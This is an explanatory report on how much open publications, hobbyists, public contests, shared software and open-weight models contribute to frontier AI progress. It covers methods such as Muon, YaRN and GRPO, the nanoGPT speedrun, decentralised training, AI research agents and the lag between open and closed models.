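After the last block, the result matches the ordinary method's, apart from rounding. Dao's team trained GPT-2 up to three times as fast as a common implementation, but trained BERT only 15 percent faster than a program already tuned for a speed record.

American government grants and corporate sponsors paid for the research behind FlashAttention. Barnett estimated that the experiments took 6 × 10²⁰ operations on hardware equal to two or three H100s. Staff from Nvidia and Meta helped write the third version in 2024. OpenAI used FlashAttention to train gpt-oss, so at least one mostly closed laboratory has benefited directly.

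It is harder to say how much time the publication saved. Two Google researchers had published a memory-saving way to compute attention in December 2021, more than five months earlier. Their method wasn't as fast, but it suggests that others were close to the idea.

### Rotary embeddings and a post on Reddit

Attention has no built-in sense of word order, so a model needs some way to mark where each token is. *Rotary position embeddings* treat the numbers that represent a token as pairs, each a point on a plane, and rotate each point by an angle that grows with the token's position. If one token is at position *m* and another at *n*, the rotations enter their comparison only through (*m* − *n*)θ, where θ is the angle per step. The model therefore learns about distances between words. Each pair *i* rotates at its own speed:

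θᵢ = *b*^(−2*i*/*d*)

Here *d* is the length of the list of numbers, and the base *b* was originally 10,000. The fast pairs distinguish neighbouring words, and the slow ones track long distances.

Jianlin Su and his colleagues developed rotary position embeddings in 2021 at Zhuiyi Technology, a Chinese company that paid for the work. Volunteers at EleutherAI then helped the method spread by testing it, explaining it in English and using it in their own models. Google adopted it in 2022 for PaLM, whose weights it never released, and OpenAI used it in gpt-oss.

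Volunteers contributed more to the next step, which was getting models to handle longer texts. Meta had trained LLaMA on texts of up to 2,048 tokens, and the model broke down on longer ones because they produced rotation angles that had not occurred in training. In June 2023 a hobbyist called kaiokendev posted a simple fix online, which was to divide every position by a constant. Dividing by four fits 8,192 positions into the range used in training. Researchers at Meta had reached the same idea and published it within days, crediting the post as concurrent work.

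At the end of that month a user called bloc97 posted an improvement on r/LocalLLaMA. Dividing every position makes neighbouring words harder to tell apart, so bloc97 raised the base *b* instead, which slows the slow pairs a lot and the fast ones hardly at all. This worked on LLaMA without further training. With three others, bloc97 developed it into a fuller method, YaRN, using computing power from Stability AI and EleutherAI. DeepSeek used YaRN to extend V3's context, and OpenAI used it in gpt-oss.

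YaRN is missing from Barnett's table, even though DeepSeek-V3 is one of his two models. He does list raising the base, but credits it to a Meta paper from late September 2023, three months after bloc97's post. Meta's researchers may not have needed the post, and they tested the idea far more thoroughly, with about 10²² operations. Still, a catalogue built from formal papers will tend to omit work first shared on a forum, so the true contribution of volunteers is larger than zero. bloc97's is one of very few documented cases in which a hobbyist's idea reached a leading laboratory's model.

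### Muon

An *optimizer* is the rule for changing a model's weights after each batch of training text. For years most developers used AdamW, which adjusts each weight separately. Muon instead calculates the changes to a whole table of weights together. Keller Jordan and other participants developed it in a public contest to train a small model as fast as possible.

A few directions usually dominate such a table of changes, and the others contribute little. Any table *G* can be written as *UΣV*ᵀ, where *Σ* holds the strength of each direction. Muon replaces *G* with approximately *UV*ᵀ, which gives every direction the same strength. It does this with a few matrix multiplications, which AI chips do very quickly. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) reported in *Muon* that the model learned over 30 percent more from the same amount of text, for less than 3 percent more running time. Such comparisons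 depend heavily on how carefully researchers tuned the older method.

Jordan announced Muon in a blog post instead of a formal paper. The project began with small models and public code, but it wasn't purely a hobby, since his co-authors included two researchers at MIT and a founder of a cloud-computing company. The Chinese company Moonshot AI paid for the expensive work of scaling Muon up. It found that Muon needed changes to work in larger models, such as adjusting the step size to the shape of each table of weights, and published them in February 2025. In later tests some attention scores grew uncontrollably, so Moonshot added a limit and named the result MuonClip. It used MuonClip to train Kimi K2, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. varunneal, who has written about the contest's later improvements to Muon, notes that Muon was also used for GLM 4.5, another Chinese model.

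Jianlin Su had joined Moonshot by then. chizkidd (2026), a blogger who has worked through the mathematics of Muon, points readers to Su's account of why the company chose it. Su thus helped bring Muon, which came from outside Moonshot, into a large model a few years after outsiders had spread an idea of his.

Essential AI, an American company, tested the optimizer separately. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports that Muon offers a better trade-off between compute and training time than AdamW, particularly when the model processes very large batches of text. PyTorch now includes both Jordan's version and Moonshot's adjustment, which lets developers reuse their AdamW settings, so laboratories can try Muon without writing much code.

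OpenAI hired Jordan around the end of 2024, but it doesn't disclose which optimizer it uses for its closed models. If it uses Muon, it may have learned the method from Jordan, in which case Moonshot's publications would have saved OpenAI only the work of scaling Muon up.

### Multi-head latent attention and GRPO

DeepSeek's own inventions are a purer example of company research. While a model generates text, it stores two lists of numbers, *keys* and *values*, for every earlier token. In long conversations, this store uses so much memory that it limits how many customers one chip can serve. *Multi-head latent attention* instead stores one compressed list per token and recovers the keys and values from it. DeepSeek introduced the method with its V2 model in May 2024 and reported that the store was 93 percent smaller than in its previous large model.

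High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, financed the development of multi-head latent attention. Barnett estimated that the published experiments used 1.56 × 10²³ operations, about 1,600 times his estimate for rotary embeddings. Moonshot adopted the technique for Kimi K2 and combined it with rotary embeddings, YaRN and Muon. K2's developers could therefore draw on two companies' research, a public contest and a forum post instead of inventing these methods themselves. This is good evidence that sharing helps developers of open-weight models catch up. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have not said whether their closed models use multi-head latent attention.

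DeepSeek also published GRPO, or *group relative policy optimization*, in February 2024 and later used it to train R1. It belongs to the stage after pre-training, which Barnett didn't cover. In *reinforcement learning* a model tries tasks and learns from a score, or reward. Older methods often trained a second large model to judge how good each attempt was compared with what one should expect. GRPO has the model answer the same question several times and uses the group as its own yardstick:

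advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

DeepSeek's GRPO training method has a model answer the same question several times, then scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If two of four answers are correct and earn 1, and the other two are wrong and earn 0, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the correct answers score +1 and the wrong ones −1. Training then makes correct answers more likely. GRPO saves memory and computation because it doesn't need a second model to estimate the expected reward, and many groups outside DeepSeek have since used or modified it. The leading closed laboratories don't publish enough about their own training to show whether GRPO helped them.

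### What volunteers make

Hobbyists on r/LocalLLaMA mostly work with finished models rather than invent methods for training new ones. Lee and colleagues, drawing on more than a hundred long discussions there, describe people who adapt these models, shrink them, evaluate them, and write software to run them at home.

Shrinking a model usually means *quantization*, which stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with 27 billion parameters takes about 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but only 13.5 at 4 bits, small enough to fit on a good gaming graphics card. Quantization can damage the model, and people often posted compressed files without testing them. In one thread, a member began measuring the damage, and others added results at 8, 6, 5 and 4 bits until the group had a usable comparison.

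Members also pooled hardware. One released a fine-tuned model called WizardVicunaLM, along with a new training method, but couldn't afford to try the method at larger sizes. Several others donated computing power and trained versions with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters. As with Vicuna, though, a company had paid to train the underlying model.

Much of the remaining effort went into repairs. Updates to the software that runs models often broke older files, so members pushed for a common format, and one of them built KoboldCpp, a more stable offshoot of the popular program llama.cpp. Lee and colleagues suggest that developers could give volunteers more time for original work by making new models compatible with such tools at release. They also note that companies have built llama.cpp into commercial products.

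### Who writes PyTorch?

Shared software seems a better place to look for a crowd, because anyone with a laptop can fix a bug. When it moved PyTorch to a new foundation, Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022) credited its success to open collaboration and mentioned thousands of contributors. Yue and Nagle (2025), in *Igniting Innovation*, counted what those people had done. A *commit* is a set of changes to the code, and an *issue* is usually a bug report or a request:

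| PyTorch contributors until 2024 | People who committed code | Share of commits | Share of issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1,942 | 71% | 53% |
| Other companies | 734 | 18% | 15% |
| Everyone else | 3,640 | 11% | 32% |

Most contributors were outside the identified companies, but they averaged about 4 commits each, compared with 45 for Meta's staff. Some may have been Meta employees using private email addresses. Outsiders' larger share of issues suggests that they are more useful for finding problems than for fixing them, although a good bug report can save a paid engineer days of work.

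Like PyTorch, Google's TensorFlow and Hugging Face's Transformers library were developed mainly by their host companies. *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects* (2024) found that the host wrote roughly 80 percent or more of the commits in each of the three projects up to September 2022, and 91 percent in Transformers. In interviews, outside engineers described private meetings between PyTorch's maintainers and selected companies. One said his employer's first goal was to make PyTorch work well on the company's own chips.

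The foundation changed who was willing to contribute. PyTorch's code was free both before and after September 2022, but Meta gave up its sole control over the project's direction to a board on which other companies had votes. Daniel Yue and Frank Nagle compared contributions before and after the move, with TensorFlow as an additional check. Participation by outside companies rose by about 25 percent and stayed higher, while Meta's rose at first and then fell sharply. Overall, the number of contributors increased only slightly. (Nagle's laboratory receives money from the Linux Foundation, which now runs PyTorch, but he and Yue say that it had no part in the study.)

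The increase in contributions came from chip makers, while cloud providers and companies that build applications contributed no more than before. Yue and Nagle attribute this to how much each depended on Meta's decisions. Chip makers have to write code that connects PyTorch to their own hardware, and Meta could have made that work worthless by dropping support for the hardware. Application companies could go on using PyTorch whatever Meta decided. So even when everyone can read and change the code, the firms with the most to contribute may hold back until they also have a say in the project's direction.

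Shared tools reach closed laboratories more directly than most techniques do. When a chip maker improves PyTorch, for example, OpenAI can benefit by installing an update. But commit counts don't measure how much faster anyone's research went.

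## How much can contributors with little computing power add?

The public speed contest that produced Muon is also the best record of what people can do for AI research without much hardware. Contestants publish every improvement with its code and timing, so researchers have been able to estimate how much the contestants added, how long it took and how much of it was new.

### The nanoGPT speed contest

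Keller Jordan started the contest in 2024 with a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Contestants train it on eight H100 chips until its *loss* on a fixed sample of web text falls to 3.28 (Jordan, 2024, *Modded-NanoGPT*). The loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 3.28 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−3.28), or about 1 in 27. Contestants may change almost anything except the stream of text, and they must repeat the run often enough to rule out luck.

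The starting point was a program by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, which needed 45 minutes. By January 2025 contestants had brought the time below 3 minutes. These were the five largest steps:

| Change | Minutes before | Minutes after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better learning rate, rotary embeddings | 45 | 31.4 | 30% |
| Muon | 31.4 | 24.9 | 21% |
| Newer activation function, normalised attention and other design changes | 22.3 | 15.2 | 32% |
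| Extra connections between layers and other changes | 10.8 | 8.2 | 24% |
| FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool for faster attention | 7.2 | 5.0 | 30% |

Later improvements were much smaller. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists sixteen changes from 2025, none of which saved more than about four seconds. In June 2026 Recursive, a company that automates AI research, put the record at 79.7 seconds in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*. That was 34 times as fast as Karpathy's program. Recursive claimed 77.5 seconds for its own system.

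Most of that speedup came from catching up with published research. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, traced the ideas behind the first 77 records, which cut the time 31-fold. Techniques taken straight from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work a factor of 3.0, and contestants' own inventions a factor of 1.6. Muon was the only invention in the first twenty records, but about a third of the later records came from inventions.

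The factor of 1.6 is the best measure of what the contest added to existing knowledge. The rest mainly shows how quickly a small public project can adopt what others have published.

The contest also depended on a few dedicated people, fewer than its reputation suggests. In a second study, METR (2026) interviewed two leading contestants and had an AI model judge the code to estimate the labour behind 82 records. The estimate was about 1,650 hours, less than one person's full-time work for a year. The true total is probably higher, since one contestant alone reported spending about 500 hours over the year thinking and chatting about ideas. Ten of the 38 contributors produced 90 percent of the speedup.

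The two contestants needed very little hardware. Each had spent $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records, and they said people commonly tried ideas on a single H100 first. One of them told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." This supports the view that outsiders with little computing power can contribute, but the contest's rules almost guarantee that contestants need little hardware, because everyone uses the same eight chips and a full test takes a few minutes.

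Speedups became more expensive once contestants had used up the ideas that were already public. METR estimated that each 1 percent of speedup cost about $200 of labour in the early records, which relied mostly on imported ideas, and about $2,500 in later ones. It also found that, among individual changes, original ones took roughly eight times as much effort per 1 percent of speedup as copied ones.

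Some of the gains carry over to larger models. Jordan used the October 2024 version of the program to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Matching the largest GPT-2 on a common test of everyday reasoning cost $233, compared with $576 using Karpathy's program. Karpathy has since put many of the contest's improvements into nanochat, his small open-source chatbot project. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Karpathy reports beating the original GPT-2 for about $73, whereas OpenAI spent roughly $43,000 in 2019. Cheaper and faster chips account for part of that saving.

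The models in the NanoGPT speedrun are still very small. One sceptical reader of *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* compared the contest to hobbyists finding better ways to grow *E. coli*, which would hardly help a well-funded laboratory. Muon is the clearest counterexample, since Moonshot and Z.ai have used it in large models. For most of the other changes, nobody has published evidence on whether they help large models.

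### Why small experiments can mislead

Jordan himself expects some of the contest's methods, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network, to fail on larger models. That structure may help a small model that trains for two minutes but hinder a large one that trains for months.

Tests on small models can also lead researchers to discard a method that would help larger ones. *Multi-query attention* saves memory by letting different parts of the attention step share stored keys and values. According to *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), researchers first tested it in 2019, mainly on small models that had memory to spare, and its value became obvious only when models grew.

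Small experiments can mislead well-funded laboratories too. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI, led by Jared Kaplan, published a rule for dividing a compute budget between a larger model and more training text. They had derived it partly from models that were too small, and it gave large models too little text. DeepMind published a better rule in 2022, along with a model called Chinchilla that followed it. The two rules worked about equally well at the sizes Kaplan's team had tested, so the error had almost no effect until developers trained larger models.

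### Gains that grow with compute

The Chinchilla rule is one of two advances that account for most of the efficiency gains identified in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). The paper examines which inventions could explain an earlier study's estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

They began with a small modern Transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much extra compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the modern components cut the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. The gains also overlapped. Multiplied together, they implied that the modern design would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9. If a crowd contributed hundreds of small improvements, their combined effect would probably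 fall short in a similar way.

Gundlach's team then trained LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes, from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each family. The comparison in Epoch AI's essay comes from this experiment. It shows the Transformer's advantage growing from 6.3-fold to 26-fold as compute increased thirtyfold, which means each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the advantage by about 2.6. The paper's current text gives slightly different figures, 7.9 and 29, for two levels of loss.

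Extending the curves to the amounts of compute that developers used in 2023 gives a total gain of 3,360. The switch from LSTMs to early Transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and the Chinchilla rule for a factor of 3.7. Because the gains multiply, Gundlach's team compared their logarithms:

ln(352 × 3.7) / ln(3,360) ≈ 0.88

On this accounting, two advances from Google and DeepMind produced 88 percent of the progress. Both became more valuable as budgets grew.

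The study's main weakness is how far it extrapolates. Epoch AI points out that the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, and below 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, while the conclusions extend to about 10²³. Over five more tenfold increases in compute, the Transformer's advantage would grow about 119-fold if each increase multiplied it by 2.6, but only 32-fold if each doubled it. The study also ends in 2023, before Muon and reasoning models, and its total leaves out improvements in data.

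Josephson reached a stronger conclusion in his guest post for Epoch AI's newsletter. He called an advance *compute-dependent* if its benefits appear only with a lot of compute, and *compute-independent* if they appear in small models and persist or grow in larger ones. His team tested three compute-independent advances on a model with 165 million parameters: layer normalisation, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention. Their combined gain was about 3.5-fold. He used earlier studies to estimate the Transformer's gain at 10- to 50-fold or more at large scale, and classified it as compute-dependent. He estimated that compute-dependent advances accounted for perhaps 99 percent of the cumulative gain.

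Gundlach's measurements don't fit that classification well. The Transformer was already about six times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations, which one H100 can do in seconds, so it is compute-independent by Josephson's definition.

Contributors with little computing power can't exploit an advance like the Transformer as fully as a large laboratory can, but they could discover one. They could also train models of several sizes, as Gundlach's team did, and check whether an advance's benefit grows with model size. The only advances they couldn't discover are those that are useless or harmful in small models, and neither study shows that most important advances are like that.

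Outsiders are at a greater disadvantage in confirming a discovery. Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies whether AI could speed up its own development, has argued that laboratories can also extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. A contestant with eight H100s could show that Muon worked in a small model, but only Moonshot's much larger runs revealed attention scores growing out of control.

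### Pooling computers over the internet

Outsiders could try to combine many small computers into a large one, but chips normally have to share their results after every batch of training text. For a model with 10 billion parameters at two bytes each, one exchange involves about 20 gigabytes. Chips in a data centre can send that in about a second, while a home connection that uploads 100 megabits per second would need almost half an hour.

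Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, from 2023, makes the exchanges much rarer. Every site starts with the same weights, trains alone for many steps and then reports how far its weights have moved. The sites average these movements and update the shared model:

new weights = old weights + *η* × average movement

Here *η* sets the size of the update, and the full method also carries over part of the previous update. All the sites then continue from the new weights. Longer gaps between exchanges reduce traffic further but let the sites' weights drift further apart, which can make the model worse.

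The American company Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1 in late 2024. Its sites exchanged results only every 100 steps and compressed them, which reduced the traffic about 400-fold. The model had 10 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²² operations at the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. The contributors supplied servers with eight H100s each, which are far more powerful than gaming computers.

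A larger run, Covenant-72B, followed in 2026. It trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took roughly 5 × 10²³ operations. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about a thousand times as many.

In December 2025, Epoch AI also found a roughly thousandfold gap in computing power between the largest decentralised training runs, which use computers connected over the internet, and frontier runs. It estimated that the largest decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier runs. If both rates continued, the gap would close in about five years. But the decentralised runs started from almost nothing, and to keep up that growth they would need far more owners of expensive chips to join.

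For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect later spread reinforcement learning over the internet, which is easier because each machine can work on its own tasks. For INTELLECT-3, it used a single cluster of 512 H200 chips and started from an open-weight model by Z.ai.

### What AI research agents change

AI agents could give outsiders something like extra staff. In 2026 Karpathy released autoresearch, a free tool that runs on one graphics chip. According to freeCodeCamp, an agent edits the training code of a small model, trains it, reads the loss, decides what to do with the change and starts again. It can do this all night without supervision.

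Volunteers working together in a project called autoresearch@home lowered the loss on Karpathy's task to 0.9372 bits per byte, according to BestHub's *Recursive AI’s First Results*. Recursive's automated system then reached 0.9109, and needed 1.3 times less training to match the volunteers' result. Recursive published material from its runs, so the volunteers can build on its work.

OpenAI runs its own contest, Parameter Golf, in which the finished model and its code must fit into 16 megabytes and training must take no more than ten minutes on eight H100s. The April 2026 entry *Record* used MuonEq-R, a variant of Muon, so ideas move from one public contest to another. OpenAI can also read every entry, which gives outsiders' ideas an unusually direct route into a mostly closed laboratory.

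AI agents have been better at refining published ideas than at inventing new ones. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how two agents did on a version of the speed contest that counts training steps instead of time. Over about two weeks, they made some 10,000 runs and used 14,000 hours of H200 time. The better agent cut the human record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, partly by building on Contra-Muon, a method that a contestant had posted publicly. When Prime Intellect told the agents to try only new ideas, they couldn't improve on the baseline.

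Newer models have done better. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 runs with 18 models, this time without internet access. The agents started from 3,290 steps, and the human record by then was 2,600. Anthropic's closed model Fable 5 got 82 percent of the way to the record, and the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got 52 percent. None of the models found a fundamentally new method. These results may still depend partly on open research, because the models learned from public papers and code during training.

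METR ran a similar test on the original contest, giving agents up to $10,000 each to improve a record from March 2026. The best agent, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5 percent faster, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made it about 1 percent faster. METR estimated that these agents were at least as cost-effective as human contestants up to a few thousand dollars, but that beyond that humans would have made more progress for the same money.

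Experiments accounted for 70 to 90 percent of most agents' costs, whereas human contestants had spent so little on computing that METR left it out of its estimate. METR thinks its set-up was wasteful, so experiments' share of the costs could fall. But as agents make it cheaper to come up with plausible ideas, outsiders' lack of chips for testing them will matter more.

Somebody also has to check what the agents produce. GPT-5 and an older Claude model seemed to make progress in METR's test, but the gains disappeared when METR repeated the runs. METR ran each claimed improvement more than 40 times to be sure of the results. The contest's maintainer judged about 70 percent of the ideas from the two best agents good enough to merge, but called them "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models. A volunteer project that receives hundreds of such submissions could spend much of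 its time and computing power sorting them. But agents can also save maintainers work. One agent, Station, found that the contest's code had been ignoring a setting for months, which no human contestant had noticed.

Laboratories use agents too, and have far more chips to run them on. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Humans still supervised that work, and Anthropic based the figures on ratings by its own models.

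Anthropic also reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies coding agents alone have more than doubled individual researchers' productivity there. Neither figure shows how much sooner Anthropic's next model will arrive.

If agents multiplied everyone's useful output by the same factor, outsiders would produce more ideas but the same share of the total. Their share would fall if progress came to depend mainly on how many experiments each group could run. It would rise only if agents were especially good at finding improvements that can be tested on a few chips.

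## Do open models push the frontier forward or follow it?

Outsiders' ideas advance the frontier most when ideas are scarcer than chips. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, an MIT study by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), tries to measure how much of recent progress came from ideas and how much from chips. It uses test scores and compute figures for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025.

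### How much of the frontier's progress came from compute?

The main test was MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Mertens and his colleagues adjusted each score *y* for lucky guesses and converted it to *log-odds*, ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)). On this scale, going from 90 to 95 percent counts for more than going from 40 to 45, because the last few questions are harder to win. They then fitted an equation with four explanatory terms:

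log-odds = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

In the compute term, ten times as much training compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to lift a model from 50 percent to about 69 percent. The period term, which Mertens and his colleagues call shared progress, is the average advantage of later models over those from before October 2023, for the same compute. The developer term, the "secret sauce" of the title, is the advantage of one company's models over those of small developers. The remainder covers everything else, such as a lucky choice in fine-tuning.

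Dividing the period effect by the compute effect turns shared progress into an amount of compute. For models released from July 2024 onwards, this gives:

10^(0.692 / 0.789) ≈ 7.5

A developer in the first period would therefore have needed 7.5 times as much compute to get the same score. Meanwhile, the compute used to train the top-scoring model grew roughly 5,000-fold, from Meta's Llama 2 70B to OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to compute.

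Their breakdown of the gains shows how different the picture is lower down. The middle column compares the best models at the start and end of the data. The right-hand column compares Google's Flan-UL2, the first model from a major developer to score 15 percent, with Nvidia's Minitron 4B, the smallest one to do so:

| Change in log-odds | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
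| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Remainder | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (rounded separately) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Shared progress contributed about a quarter as much as compute at the frontier, so open publication contributed at most that much. By contrast, Minitron slightly outscored Flan-UL2 with a fiftieth of the compute, and shared and private methods contributed about equally to that saving. When small developers are included, the reduction in compute was nearly 8,000-fold.

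The fiftyfold figure overstates the saving, however, because it counts only the compute used to retrain an existing model. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and retraining the result on the larger model's outputs.

### How reliable is the 80 to 90 percent?

The 5,000-fold figure depends on an outsider's guess that GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10²⁷ operations to train. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a later model, is also speculative but only an eighth as large. If GPT-4.5 used the same amount of compute as Grok 4, compute grew about 600-fold, which would still explain most of the gain.

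Mertens and his colleagues also repeated their analysis without such guesses. That left DeepSeek-V3 as the best model, and although the compute used to train the top model then grew only about 80-fold, they again found that compute mattered most. But they seem to have overstated V3's compute. Their figure of 10²⁵·⁸ operations matches a calculation that counts all 671 billion of V3's parameters, although the model uses only 37 billion for each token. Epoch AI's figure for R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, is 4 × 10²⁴ operations, about a sixteenth of their figure for V3.

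By Epoch AI's figure, compute grew only about fivefold between Llama 2 70B and DeepSeek-V3, which would explain less than a third of the improvement. This correction is rough, because new inputs would also change the 0.79 estimate, but it suggests that better methods and data did more than compute to improve the best open-weight models over that period. The conclusion that compute dominates is better supported for GPT-4.5 than for V3.

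The study can't show how much openness contributed to the 7.5-fold gain, either. The period term reflects anything that made later models better on average, including published papers, leaks, staff who changed jobs, and discoveries that several companies made independently. It would also reflect a general habit of training on questions that resemble the test.

The gain is also hard to tie to particular releases. Nearly all of it came between the first period and the second, which began in October 2023, and the estimate for the third period is no higher than for the second. The estimates are also very uncertain. The standard error on the period effect alone implies a range of about 4-fold to 16-fold.

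Some benefits of published research may be hidden in the compute term. If a free tool lets a company train on twice as many chips, the equation counts the resulting gain as an effect of compute. The same could happen with methods that work better at larger scale. Mertens and colleagues looked for this by letting the value of compute change over time. It rose slightly in the later periods, but the increase was not statistically significant.

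The data end in March 2025. They leave out reasoning models because nobody had good figures for the computation those models use while answering. When the researchers added ten of them, including o1, frontier progress depended less on scale, but compute was still the largest factor. A second test, on difficult mathematics problems, gave broadly similar results, with an 11-fold gain from shared progress.

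### How far behind are open models?

The open-model lag shows more directly who leads. Researchers measure it by counting the days since a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a recent example. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Because the lag grows this way between open releases, an average over several months is more informative than the figure on release day.

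Epoch AI measures how far open models lag behind the best closed models with its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. In October 2025 it reported an average lag of three months, or about 7 points. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports an average of four months and 8 points for January to May 2026. Epoch AI's margins of error for single models span about 10 points, so the increase may not mean much.

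The lag is often longer on specialised tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, could break into computer systems. On short tasks it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, but in simulated attacks on whole networks it only matched Opus 4.5, which was seven months older. AISI had found a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025.

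The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes the two tests as 70 short tasks and a smaller set of simulated attacks. One of the attacks had 32 steps, which AISI thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI trusted the simulations less because there were fewer of them and they had no active defenders. It also thought that tuning the software around the models might have produced slightly better results.

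Later measurements don't show the gap closing further. In October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 trailed by six to seven months on its own index of cyber skills, as Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* records. These are the main measurements:

| Measured by | Skill | Open-model lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months |
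| AISI, models up to June 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General | 93 days |

The choice of test can greatly change how far open models appear to trail closed ones. Raschka puts Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind at its release in July 2024. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, the same model was the first open one to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, but GPT-4 was more than a year old by then. High scores also don't guarantee usefulness. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that customers pay Anthropic for.

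Most people also can't run the open models that trail the frontier by so little. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes and that Mozilla's suggested set-up uses at least 64 AI chips. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the top model. A hobbyist or small university group is therefore working much further behind the frontier than the short lags suggest.

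### Why a short lag doesn't show that open models speed up the frontier

A lag in months depends on the closed frontier's speed as well as the distance to it:

lag ≈ gap in points / points the closed frontier gains per month

If open models trail the closed frontier by 8 points, they are eight months behind when the frontier gains one point a month, but four months behind when it gains two. The lag in months can therefore halve because closed laboratories have sped up, even if the gap in points stays the same.

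An open model that lags by only a few months can still be noticeably less capable than the best closed models. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, a level it reached 3.4 months after GPT-5.4. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) notes that Claude Fable 5 already scored 60. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. These comparisons use public release dates, but closed laboratories may have had equally good models earlier.

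Extrapolating the lag is risky. In mid-2026, Dborin (2026), a founder of the AI company Doubleword, extended a trend on the Artificial Analysis index in *Prediction*, and the trend reached parity between open and closed models on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days using a related index. Dborin had already found a reason to doubt the trend, because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. Open models had nearly caught up in coding, where they had once been 15 months behind, but had fallen further behind on most other benchmarks.

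Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in less than a year. But followers can improve faster than leaders by copying them, and that advantage shrinks as the gap closes.

Openness could move the frontier if, for example, an open model reached a new level of capability before any closed one, or a leading laboratory adopted an open developer's method that it didn't already have. The lag between open and closed models doesn't measure either of these.

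### How followers keep up with less compute

In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The essay covers three ways companies with much less compute might stay close: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the outputs of the leaders' models.

Inventions such as DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention have clearly helped open models. Laboratories with little compute have a strong reason to look for savings, and a failed experiment wastes less compute when the training run is small. But larger companies can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI therefore doubts that poorer laboratories find new methods faster.

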